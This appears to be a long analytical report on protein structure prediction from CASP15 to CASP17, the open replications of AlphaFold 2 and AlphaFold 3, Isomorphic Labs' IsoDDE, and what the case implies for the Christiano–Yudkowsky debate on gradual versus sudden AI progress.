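None of the CASP15 medians reaches the 92.4 that AlphaFold 2 scored in CASP14, probably because the targets were harder. The standard AlphaFold 2 dropped by 6.5 points between the two rounds, and the lack of manual intervention explains little of that, since DeepMind's interventions in 2020 had added only about one point on average. Free modelling targets made up 36% of the units in CASP15, compared with 24% in CASP14, although the assessors had switched to an automatic method of classifying them. Comparing entrants with AlphaFold 2 on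 the same proteins avoids this problem, and on that test the leading groups had passed it by the summer of 2022.

PEZYFoldings and UM-TBM also placed side chains somewhat more accurately in CASP15 than AlphaFold 2 had in CASP14. The UM-TBM team had designed a refinement step specifically for this.

The differences hardly mattered for many practical purposes. Simpkin and colleagues conclude that many of the predicted structures, including those from language models, could be used to solve most crystal structures after some editing, such as cutting away uncertain regions. For protein complexes, however, the differences were large. Edmunds and colleagues report that the standard version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes came 31st in that category, with a summed z-score of 12.3 compared with the winner's 35.4.

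### CASP16: small gains on a solved problem

By CASP16, in 2024, predictions of single chains had little room left to improve. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* covers 74 units in the main phase of the contest, and at least one group predicted the right fold for each. On most units, nearly all groups produced high-quality models that differed very little. The assessors call the progress since CASP15 "subtle", although more groups now outperformed ColabFold. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, also see hardly any room for improvement in the backbone.

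Yang's laboratory took the top three places and consistently did better than its rivals. The assessors also write that no group stood out, which can be true as well because the laboratory's lead was steady but small. No group came within half a point of the best GDT_HA on more than about a fifth of the units.

Of the 69 groups that described their methods, more than half still used AlphaFold 2 and nearly half used AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind had made available through a web server as the round began. No group relied on a language model alone. Groups that used either version of AlphaFold did better on average than groups that used neither, but this difference may partly reflect the skill of the teams, since strong teams may be more likely to adopt the strongest tools.

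To isolate the network's contribution, the organisers asked each group for an extra model of every target, made with the same alignments from ColabFold. Any remaining difference would then come from the network and how the group ran it. This could have shown whether anyone had a better design than AlphaFold 2, but too few groups took part for firm conclusions.

Because so many groups use related networks, they tend to make the same mistakes. One target, T1207-D1, was a piece of a long viral protein, cut at points where the virus does not cut it. In the experimental structure, a helical segment at the end of the piece had folded back and formed part of a sheet. Most models showed this segment as an extended helix, probably because AlphaFold 2 and similar programs change their predictions too little when part of a protein is missing. A few groups got it right, including Björn Wallner's in Sweden,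 which did so in four of its five models.

Many groups remained weak at choosing the best of their candidate models. In CASP15, ranking five models at random would have put the best one first 20% of the time, and only about two thirds of groups did better than that. The winner, PEZYFoldings, was slightly below 20%. Choosing is harder when the five models are nearly identical, as AlphaFold 2's often are. The CASP16 organisers tested selection on its own by giving entrants about 8,000 ready-made models per target, and the assessors still describe selection as a persistent weakness.

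### CASP17 and EnsembleFold

The organisers moved CASP17 away from the problem that AlphaFold 2 had largely solved. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) says that the CASP16 results suggest a plateau and that the new round's main goal is breakthroughs in areas where deep learning has not yet produced them. For single proteins, the organisers looked for membrane proteins, very large proteins, and proteins with few known relatives, such as those from viruses and parasites.

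Interest had also shifted to complexes. During the season, the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* listed 721 first-choice models of single proteins from 99 groups, and 2,321 of protein complexes. The final ranking may cover more single chains, because assessors can also score individual chains from complexes, as they did in CASP16.

The conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. That day, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories. According to Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* ("Chinese research team takes several first places in international protein structure prediction contest"), the team led in single-protein prediction on both the combined score and overall structural accuracy. It also came first in predicting how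 many copies of each chain a complex contains, and in the overall ranking for protein complexes.

The team's program, EnsembleFold, combines several existing kinds of method:

1. It expands the evolutionary information available for the target.
2. Several prediction engines generate candidate structures in parallel.
3. It assesses the candidates and selects among them.

The team adapted the program to the Tianhe supercomputer in Tianjin. Wei Zheng of Nankai University, previously at the University of Michigan, leads the team with the centre's chief scientist, Meng Xiangfei. Zheng's CASP16 slides, *EnsembleFold*, present an earlier version for proteins with more than one shape. It ran on several alignments and clustered the resulting structures, but Zheng noted that confidence scores were not sensitive enough to pick out the right shape. The team's public server for CASP17, *MIEnsembles-Server*,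 also combines end-to-end deep learning, sampling of alignments and clustering of structures.

Zheng is also first author of the paper on D-I-TASSER, a program that combines distances and other constraints from deep learning with a statistical energy function. Nankai University (2025) says D-I-TASSER is more accurate than AlphaFold 3. Mao and Yang do not name EnsembleFold's prediction engines, so it is unclear how much of the system is the team's own and whether any of it comes from DeepMind.

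The claim that EnsembleFold came first comes from the supercomputing centre's own article, which gives ranks but no scores. The article is therefore not evidence that EnsembleFold won by a wide margin, as AlphaFold 2 did in 2020. A narrow win would fit the two previous rounds better, but a large one is possible because the organisers chose harder proteins, which left more room for improvement.

### Catch-up time by route

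None of the successful efforts gives a clear date for an independent reconstruction, if that strictly means one that used neither DeepMind's code nor its trained weights. The teams that retrained AlphaFold 2 could consult its released code, and RoseTTAFold2 was trained partly on structures predicted with AlphaFold 2's weights. The months in the table are counted from the opening of the CASP14 conference on 30 November 2020.

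| Route | Date | Months after CASP14 | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running DeepMind's code and weights | July 2021 | 7.5 | Essentially the same |
| ColabFold | August 2021 | 8.5 | About the same in CASP15 |
| Retraining: OpenFold | June 2022 | 19 | Within about one point of GDT_TS |
| Retraining: HelixFold and Uni-Fold | July and August 2022 | 19–20 | About the same in the developers' tests |
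| Building on AlphaFold 2: CASP15 leaders | Summer 2022; results in December | 18–21; results at 24 | Median GDT_TS up to 3.8 points higher |
| Different design: ESMFold | July 2022 | 20 | Clearly lower |
| Different design: OmegaFold | July 2022 | 20 | Similar in the developers' tests |
| Different design: RoseTTAFold2 | May 2023 | 30 | Equal in the developers' tests; 28th in CASP15 |

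## How long did the lead of AlphaFold 3 and its successors last?

Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, published AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 but withheld the code. Within about six months, other teams had released programs that came close to it on many tasks, but they took about two years to come close on antibodies. By then Isomorphic Labs had announced a stronger system, which outsiders cannot run.

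### What AlphaFold 3 added

AlphaFold 2 takes only chains of amino acids as input. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and ligands, small molecules that bind to proteins and include many drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes two main changes to the network.

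The first is the Pairformer, a simpler replacement for the Evoformer. Four small blocks process the alignment at the start and pass the result to the pair table. The 48 blocks that follow do not use the alignment.

The second is a diffusion module, which generates the atom positions. DeepMind added random noise to measured positions and trained the network to recover the originals. Removing small amounts of noise trained it on local chemistry, such as bond lengths, and removing large amounts trained it on the overall arrangement. To make a prediction, the module starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step, guided by the pair table. It works on atoms directly, so it does not need AlphaFold 2's residue frames and side-chain angles, which are awkward to define for an arbitrary drug molecule.

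Each random start gives a somewhat different structure, so Abramson and colleagues generated 25 per target in most tests and kept the one with the highest confidence score. With diffusion, the network may also produce a neat structure for a stretch of protein that has none. To discourage this, the team added predictions from the previous AlphaFold to the training data, because those predictions show such stretches as long, loose loops.

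### The margin over earlier tools

AlphaFold 3's clearest gain was on ligands. The PoseBusters test set contains 428 proteins with bound ligands, and a prediction succeeds if the ligand's RMSD is below 2 Å. The review *Beyond rigid docking* reports a 42% success rate for RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a general program that Baker's laboratory developed at the same time as AlphaFold 3. Abramson and colleagues give a P value of 4.45 × 10^−25 for AlphaFold 3's advantage over it, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference. With 428 complexes, that implies AlphaFold 3 succeeded on roughly three quarters. The same calculation gives a success rate of about half for Vina, a classical docking program, even though Vina was given the protein's measured structure.

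On ten RNA targets from CASP15, AlphaFold 3 did better on average than the best fully automatic entry but worse than the best entry with expert help. It placed antibodies on their targets much more accurately than DeepMind's earlier program for complexes. For protein complexes in general, Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found it only slightly ahead of methods based on AlphaFold 2, and no longer ahead once those methods generated very large numbers of candidates.

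### Release terms and replies

DeepMind published detailed pseudocode with the paper and opened a free server for non-commercial use. In November 2024 it released the code that runs the network, as *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) confirmed on the 27th. The licence still bars commercial use. Researchers must get the trained weights from DeepMind through an official access process, according to *Blitz* (2026), a paper on speeding up the program.

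*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) credits this episode with spurring the development of Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Others responded too:

| Program | Developer | First public version | Months after the AlphaFold 3 paper | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | 4 | Permissive licence |
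| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6.5 | Fully open source |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | January 2025 | 8 | Commercial use allowed |
| Boltz-2 | MIT | June 2025 | 13 | Permissive licence |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | AlQuraishi's laboratory and partners | October 2025 | 17 | Commercial use allowed |
| ESMFold2 | Biohub, a biomedical institute | May 2026 | 24 | Fully open source |
| OpenDDE | Aureka AI Research | July 2026 | 26 | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence |

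The review *AI-enabled protein design facilitates future plant research and crop breeding* lists Baidu's HelixFold3, along with Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, as replicating most of AlphaFold 3's functions.

Chai-1 came out before AlphaFold 3's code, and Boltz-1 came out in the same month as the code, so both teams must have worked mainly from the published description. Both models are therefore clearer cases of independent reconstruction than any of the copies of AlphaFold 2.

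The licences affect research as well as business. When Microsoft tested its new program, BioEmu2, against other structure predictors, it left out AlphaFold 3 because of its licence terms. Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *BioEmu2*, instead reran Boltz-1, OpenFold3, Protenix, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE, which all have licences suitable for commercial use, and found BioEmu2 about as accurate as those programs.

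### Near parity on most tasks within months

*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, a paper by the program's developers, reports that Boltz-1, Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 performed about equally well. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better on complexes with RNA and DNA, while the differences on protein pairs and ligands were within the margin of error. The programs differed more in how often their structures were physically possible. About 58% of AlphaFold 3's structures passed every check, compared with 43% of Boltz-1's and 27% of Chai-1's. Boltz-1x, a later version of Boltz-1, raised its share to 97%.

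An outside test on ligands supports the claim of near parity. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared predictions with 489 measured structures of one enzyme, each bound to a different ligand. AlphaFold 3 put the ligand in the right area 92% of the time, Boltz-2 91% and Chai-1 90%, compared with 80% for a conventional docking program.

Parity on ligands may partly reflect a weakness that all these programs share. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four leading programs on Runs N' Poses, a set of 2,600 protein–ligand structures newer than the training data. They conclude that the programs largely memorise how ligands sit in known structures, which limits their use for designing new drugs.

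### Antibodies took longer

An antibody is an immune protein that binds to a particular target, and the two do not share an evolutionary history that would show up in a sequence alignment. Assessors usually score predictions of how the two bind with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the predicted contact surface between two chains matches the real one. A score of 0.23 counts as acceptable and 0.8 as high quality.

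AlphaFold 3's early rivals were clearly behind it on immune proteins. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* found AlphaFold 3 generally better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on both antibodies and T-cell receptors. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Aureka AI Research, 2026), the paper on OpenDDE, reports success rates on a set of recent antibody structures: 17% for Chai-1, 22% for OpenFold3 and 25% for Boltz-1, but about 50% for Protenix-v1 and ESMFold2.

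Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, measured 48% for AlphaFold 3 on the same set. Their figures for Protenix-v1 and ESMFold2 are within about four percentage points of Aureka's, so the two sets of results are roughly comparable. On antibodies, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and even OpenFold3, which came out 17 months after AlphaFold 3, therefore succeeded at most about half as often as AlphaFold 3.

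Sources disagree about whether Boltz-2 is more accurate than AlphaFold 3. The review *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* says it is notably better on antibodies, but *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* describes it as slightly less accurate overall. Isomorphic Labs says its own new system produced 2.3 times as many high-quality antibody predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, which would mean that AlphaFold 3 produced about 8.6 times as many as Boltz-2 on that test.

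The best comparison of the later programs is by Jang and colleagues at KAIST in Korea, who did not help make any of them. They ran four programs on FoldBench, a public benchmark of structures with little similarity to the training data, and on two sets of more complicated complexes. The table shows the percentage of successes when each program chose the best of 25 structures by its own confidence score.

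| Task (number of cases) | AlphaFold 3 | Protenix-v1 | ESMFold2 | OpenDDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody and target, acceptable (170) | 52.4 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 59.4 |
| Antibody and target, high quality (170) | 24.7 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 29.4 |
| Two other proteins, acceptable (274) | 74.1 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 74.1 |
| Protein and ligand (526) | 61.2 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 55.3 |
| Two proteins joined by a "molecular glue" drug (88) | 31.8 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 31.8 |
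| Active cell-surface receptor with ligand (69) | 49.3 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Most of these differences are too small to matter, because a success rate near 50% on 170 cases has a standard error of almost four points. AlphaFold 3 no longer has a clear lead on FoldBench, although no rival beats it on the last two rows, which require several parts of a complex to be right at once. Its antibody predictions keep improving when users run as many as 1,000 random seeds. Jang and colleagues used five, so the table may not show its best performance.

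Protenix-v1 is a 2026 version of ByteDance's program, and ESMFold2 came out in May of that year, so the open programs drew level on antibodies about two years after AlphaFold 3. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* goes further and says that ESMFold2, OpenDDE and a newer Protenix now beat AlphaFold 3. Tamarind offers these programs to customers, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it says it began as a sceptic because many earlier claims to have matched AlphaFold 3 had failed independent tests.

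### IsoDDE and the return of a private lead

On 10 February 2026, 21 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. The company reports four main results:

- On the Runs N' Poses cases least like the training data, IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3.
- On 334 antibody structures unlike known ones, it produces 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions.
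- It predicts how strongly a drug binds more accurately than physics-based methods, which need a measured structure to start from.
- It can find binding sites on a protein from the sequence alone. In one example it located a hidden site on cereblon, a protein that drug developers had targeted for 15 years mainly through a different site.

If the first result is right, IsoDDE has made progress on low-similarity targets, where AlphaFold 3 and its open counterparts are weak. In tests by Jang and colleagues, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on only 29% of a low-similarity subset of Runs N' Poses, ESMFold2 on 28% and Protenix-v1 on 21%.

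Outsiders can read the technical report and download the public benchmarks, but they cannot run IsoDDE on them. In *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, the researcher amorehead points out that third parties therefore cannot verify the results, and that the company reported nothing on DNA or RNA, so the new system may be more specialised than AlphaFold 3. CASP could test IsoDDE without revealing how it works, as it did with AlphaFold 2 in 2020. The results announced so far are on structures or measurements that were already known.

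AlQuraishi nevertheless told *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, that the work was an advance on the scale of a new AlphaFold. He was most impressed by the results on unfamiliar drug molecules, which suggested to him that Isomorphic had done something new. Max Jaderberg, the company's president, called its models "profoundly different" from other efforts and said it had no plans to reveal how they work.

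OpenDDE, which appeared five months later, is the most direct open attempt to match IsoDDE so far. Aureka AI Research describes its accuracy as "IsoDDE-level", which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. Aureka's own chart of antibody results still shows a gap between the two systems, and the developers say they have not optimised OpenDDE for ligands. Aureka reports a 70% success rate on FoldBench's antibodies, while Jang and colleagues got 59% in independent tests. In those tests, OpenDDE produced 1.2 times as many high-quality antibody predictions as AlphaFold 3; Isomorphic claims 2.3 times as many for IsoDDE, on a different set. OpenDDE did worse than AlphaFold 3 on ligands.

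Better selection among predicted structures could narrow the gap on antibodies. With hundreds of random seeds per target, Aureka found at least one acceptable structure for more than 90% of FoldBench's antibodies, but OpenDDE's confidence score often failed to identify it. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT told Callaway and Naddaf that, after IsoDDE, ESMFold2's good results on interacting proteins did not much surprise him.

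As of December 2026, Isomorphic Labs probably has a private lead on unfamiliar ligands and a smaller one on antibodies. The evidence for both leads comes from the company's own figures, which no outside group has shown it can match.

General coding agents cannot yet replace specialised networks for predicting protein structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic a fixed time to predict CASP16 structures without using another neural network. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without. With the databases, agents nearly matched AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close template, but scored less than half as high as it did on proteins with none.

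### Why the replies came faster this time

The table counts months from the day each result became public, which was the opening of the CASP14 conference for AlphaFold 2 and the publication of the paper for AlphaFold 3.

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full description of the method | 7.5 months | Same day |
| DeepMind's code | 7.5 months | 6 months |
| Commercial use of the weights | Allowed after 13 months | Not allowed |
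| Early reply | RoseTTAFold, 6.5 months; clearly less accurate | Chai-1, 4 months; close on many tasks |
| Similar accuracy from newly trained weights | 19–20 months | 6.5 months on many tasks, about 24 on antibodies |

Early publication of the method explains part of the difference. Chai Discovery and the MIT team had full pseudocode from the first day, while Baker's laboratory had only the outline from a conference talk. But the first retrained copies of AlphaFold 2 still took 11 months to appear after DeepMind had published everything except the training code.

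Teams reproducing AlphaFold 2 had less reason to hurry, because its weights soon became free for everyone. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs withheld commercial rights to AlphaFold 3, leaving drug companies without a version they could use. This probably attracted competitors, because whoever offered an alternative first could expect many users.

The later teams also had more to build on. AlphaFold 3 processes its pair table in much the same way as AlphaFold 2, and by 2024 researchers had several working copies of AlphaFold 2. The new part of AlphaFold 3, the diffusion module, is a fairly standard design. Each open release then helped the next. Aureka, for example, acknowledges the AlphaFold, OpenFold and Protenix teams for their code and, in some cases, for training data.

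More of the competitors had money, too. Besides university laboratories, they included ByteDance, Baidu, Microsoft, an institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded, and a start-up. They needed the money because competing had become more expensive. Aureka used about 414,000 GPU-hours to train OpenDDE, most of them on 400 GPUs over six weeks. That is about 17,000 GPU-days, whereas one training run of AlphaFold 2 took an estimated 1,100 to 2,200, although on different chips. Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $2.1 billion in May, so it has far more to spend.

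DeepMind trained both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 on public data, so training data cannot explain why competitors responded sooner to AlphaFold 3. Training data could, however, explain a longer lead for IsoDDE. Isomorphic's director of machine learning told *Nature* that the company uses public and synthetic data and also tries to license other sources. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that the company had tried extensively to get access to drug companies' private structures, so nobody outside knows how much of the improvement comes from them. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because Corso's team is still making gains with public data. If an open program trained only on public structures matched IsoDDE's results on the hardest Runs N' Poses cases, that could settle the disagreement. If none does, rivals may need private data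 as well as Isomorphic's method.

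## What does the case show about sudden leads in AI?

AlphaFold 2 has become a common example in the dispute over whether advanced AI will arrive through steady improvement that everyone can see coming or through a jump that puts one developer far ahead. It shows that a single laboratory can get years ahead of about a hundred competitors on a well-measured task, with almost no warning to outsiders. It is much weaker evidence that such a lead lasts or brings power. DeepMind gave its lead away within eight months, and there is no sign that it made money from the program first.

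### Gradual progress or a jump

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay. He argues that when many people are trying to build something, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first, and that version is already useful. An AI that transforms the world should therefore follow AIs that change it a great deal. He forecasts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022), a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander. Christiano still gives faster progress about a one-in-three chance.

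Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a jump is much more likely. Alexander explains that the answer affects how people should prepare. If progress is gradual, governments will see the danger coming and developers can test weaker systems first. If it is sudden, whoever builds the first powerful system needs every safeguard ready beforehand.

In September 2021, two months after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, Yudkowsky wrote a critique of Christiano's essay. He said that people who found the essay convincing were the sort who get "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". (AlphaGo, also built by DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and GPT-3 is OpenAI's 2020 language model.) He argued that if progress were smooth, somebody else would have had a program 90% as good as AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind built it.

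Alexander also argued that forerunners are easy to find in hindsight. AlphaFold 1 was a forerunner of AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. Steady technical improvement can therefore produce a sudden change in what people can do. He illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society, although its rate of growth has not changed.

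### Christiano on AlphaFold

The two men then debated this in an online chat. Christiano said that if prototypes can jump from useless to hugely important, some should already have done so in other fields. Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 counted, or whether Christiano would reject it because it had not doubled the world economy. Christiano replied, "I have no idea what AlphaFold 2 is good for", and added that he did not know how many people worked on the problem either. He guessed that its value was fairly small.

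He said he would be surprised, and would change his mind, if research produced something worth far more than it cost. But a return of ten times the cost would not surprise him in a case that someone had picked because it went well. If AlphaFold 2 cost $50 million, an invented figure, its value would have to be well above $500 million to count against his view. Nobody has a reliable number for the cost or the value, and DeepMind's income is no guide to the value because it gave the program away. Discussing a coding program in the same chat, Yudkowsky similarly said that a company may earn far less from a technology than the technology is worth.

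Christiano expects jumps mainly where people have spent little money before. His best guess was that DeepMind's Go programs were about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, because a large laboratory had taken on a problem that individual programmers used to work on. He did not apply this explanation to proteins, but it fits AlphaFold 2 fairly well. AlphaFold 2 was also about ten years ahead by some measures, and its rivals were small university groups.

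### Who was caught out?

One reader of the debate checked Yudkowsky's charge against predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users tend to share Christiano's outlook. The users had been wrong more about when breakthroughs would come than about the direction of progress. They had expected a breakthrough in protein structure prediction before 2031, but probably not as early as 2020. Before AlphaGo was widely known, they had given a computer about a 30% chance of beating a top Go player in 2016.

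Specialists were surprised too. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) describes AlphaFold 2's performance as unanticipated, and according to Blopig the result left computational biologists wondering what had happened. But this surprise counts against the gradual view only if the rival view predicted better, and Yudkowsky had not forecast AlphaFold 2 either. He had said since 2008 that superintelligent AI would solve protein folding, but a far weaker system did it. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, he had accepted other forecasters' estimate that AlphaGo had a 20% chance of winning. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky treated such surprises as support for his own view without saying in advance where they would occur.

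Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one question on which they disagreed beforehand: whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence, but it is cleaner than the evidence from AlphaFold 2 because both men gave their forecasts in advance.

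### From one jump to a lead in AI

The argument from AlphaFold 2 to sudden leads in AI has three steps:

1. One laboratory jumped far ahead of its rivals on a measured task.
2. Broad measures of AI progress did not show the jump.
3. A smooth overall trend therefore does not rule out a large lead in one capability.

The size of the jump is well established. On the hardest targets AlphaFold 2 scored 87 and the runner-up scored about 61, only about 70% as high. The closest another laboratory came to a slightly worse AlphaFold 2 was RoseTTAFold, which appeared about half a year after the original and drew on DeepMind's outline. DeepMind did have slightly worse versions of its own, including the one it used on coronavirus proteins in early 2020. Christiano's rule that a worse version comes first therefore held inside DeepMind but failed between laboratories, and the gap between laboratories is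 what matters to anyone worried about one developer pulling ahead.

Broad measures missed the jump, partly because a better protein program could not affect general AI benchmarks, which in 2020 tested things like language, images and games. Tracking the largest training runs would not have revealed it either, since GPT-3 took far more computing to train. Wider effects have also been hard to detect, and five years after CASP14 Innovation Growth Lab still found only limited robust evidence that AI was affecting science as a whole.

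A large jump on one task barely moves an average over many tasks. Suppose an index averages scores on 100 tasks, each of which normally improves by four points in two years. If one task improves by 25 points instead, the index rises by 4.21 points rather than 4. But if a system improved by 25 points on every task at once, the index would rise by 25 points. AlphaFold 2 is therefore evidence about leads in single capabilities, but little evidence about whether general intelligence could arrive suddenly. A lead in one capability could still be dangerous if that capability were, for example, breaking into computer systems.

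### Two years between measurements

CASP's timetable made the advance look more abrupt than it was. A gain of 25 points over two years averages about one point a month. DeepMind's progress was less even than that, but a monthly public test would probably have shown several smaller jumps, and it would have given rivals more than six months' warning before the conference.

Secrecy can explain some of the gap between DeepMind and its rivals. After Baker's laboratory heard an outline of the method, it closed between a quarter and half of the gap in about six months. If DeepMind had shared that outline in 2019, its lead at CASP14 might have been smaller by a similar fraction. Infrequent measurement cannot explain the gap, because CASP tested all the groups on the same proteins at the same time.

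Christiano thinks that technologies that seem to appear suddenly now come mostly from private projects that put in perhaps 20 person-years before announcing anything, so outsiders see a leap where insiders saw a series of improvements. AlphaFold 2 fits this description well, since its 18 joint first authors would have put in 36 person-years if they had all worked on it full time for two years. An advance that only insiders could see coming is still sudden for a competitor or a government. Christiano thought surprises of this kind were already becoming rare, but Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE, which outsiders still cannot run, suggests that they have not disappeared from this field.

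### Was the field crowded?

Christiano expects smooth progress in crowded fields and allows for jumps in neglected ones. One critic objected that this prediction depends on where the boundary of a field lies. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but many were working on balloons and airships. Protein structure prediction has the same ambiguity:

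| Boundary of the field | Who was in it before CASP14 | What Christiano's view implies |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure prediction | About 100 groups | Smooth progress |
| Prediction by large, well-funded teams | DeepMind and perhaps one or two other technology companies | Jumps are possible |
| End-to-end networks that read whole alignments | DeepMind and at most a few small groups | Jumps are likely |

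Many people were working on protein structure prediction. Lupas and colleagues describe half a century of sustained effort on the problem. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi lists eight scientists outside DeepMind whom he considers at least as capable as himself, and says there are many more.

Measured by spending, protein structure prediction was a thin field, since even the leading university groups had little computing and drug companies had largely stayed away. Christiano's argument is about investment, so spending is the fairer measure, and it supports his explanation. But nobody has the authority to set the boundary between a thin field and a crowded one, and after the event each side can choose the boundary that suits it. An observer in 2019 who counted teams instead of money would have expected no jump.

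The same difficulty applies to AI in general. Total spending is now enormous, but this argument depends on how much of it goes to the approach that turns out to work, and nobody knows beforehand which approach that will be. Yudkowsky argues that advances often come from areas with too little investment for two groups to be trying the same thing. He notes that when DeepMind built AlphaGo, no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computers was attempting anything similar.

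Christiano replies that in important fields, money usually reaches a new approach well before it overtakes the old one, so people can see it catching up. Events since 2020 partly test this claim. With more money in the field, rivals came close to AlphaFold 3 on many tasks sooner than they had matched AlphaFold 2. That fits his view, although money was not the only reason. IsoDDE fits it less well, since Isomorphic Labs appears to have kept a lead for ten months in a field that is no longer short of money.

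### What the lead was worth

For seven and a half months, only DeepMind could run AlphaFold 2. Other scientists had to do without the best predictions, which was frustrating but gave the company no evident power over anyone. DeepMind also had too little time to turn its lead into a drug, and even the 19 months that retraining took would not have been enough.

DeepMind gained mainly reputation from AlphaFold 2. It calls the system its first major proof that AI can be a powerful tool for science, and the work won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. That reputation probably helped Isomorphic Labs raise money in 2026. If so, the financial benefit was indirect and came years after other groups had caught up with AlphaFold 2.

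Yudkowsky was right that AlphaFold 2 crossed a threshold of usefulness, since crystallographers could use its CASP14 models to solve a structure when the next best models were of little use. But the threshold was not sharp, because crystallographers could later solve other proteins' structures with RoseTTAFold's models, which were less accurate than AlphaFold 2's.

His suggestion that AlphaFold 2 would start to replace experiments looks weaker. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins with better and worse AlphaFold 2 predictions, in a sample of 530,495. Where usable predictions covered the whole protein, deposits of experimental structures rose by 41%. Follow-up work on already-studied proteins rose by 64%. AlphaFold 2 may have replaced some experiments, but it made others easier. The overall effect was more laboratory work, and that work was closer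 to what scientists already knew.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 had made little difference to the economy. Yudkowsky attributed this to regulation rather than to limits in the technology. He said scientists can design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. He expects a sufficiently powerful AI to bypass such obstacles, so a small economic effect beforehand does not reassure him. Christiano does not count a technology with little economic effect as an example of the kind of jump he considers unlikely. AlphaFold 2 cannot settle this disagreement, because it only predicts structures and people have to do everything else.

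### One case, chosen because it was striking

Alexander compares much of the debate to a tennis match in which the players hit analogies back and forth. Yudkowsky and Christiano each favour analogies that support their own conclusions. Yudkowsky's favourites include nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaFold, while Christiano prefers the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, ships and world output.

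A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. The forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated that about 24% of technologies have had a discontinuity, while Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the prior for AI might be as low as 5%. Suppose the "jumpy" view implies a jump like AlphaFold 2's in 24% of fields and the gradual view implies one in 5%. If someone had picked protein prediction at random, the jump would favour the jumpy view by 24 to 5, or 4.8 to 1. But suppose people look through 20 fields and talk about whichever one jumped. The chance of finding at least one jump is then:

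jumpy view: 1 − 0.76^20 = 99.6%

gradual view: 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. Someone who began undecided should now be 83% confident in the jumpy view in the first case, but only 61% confident in the second.

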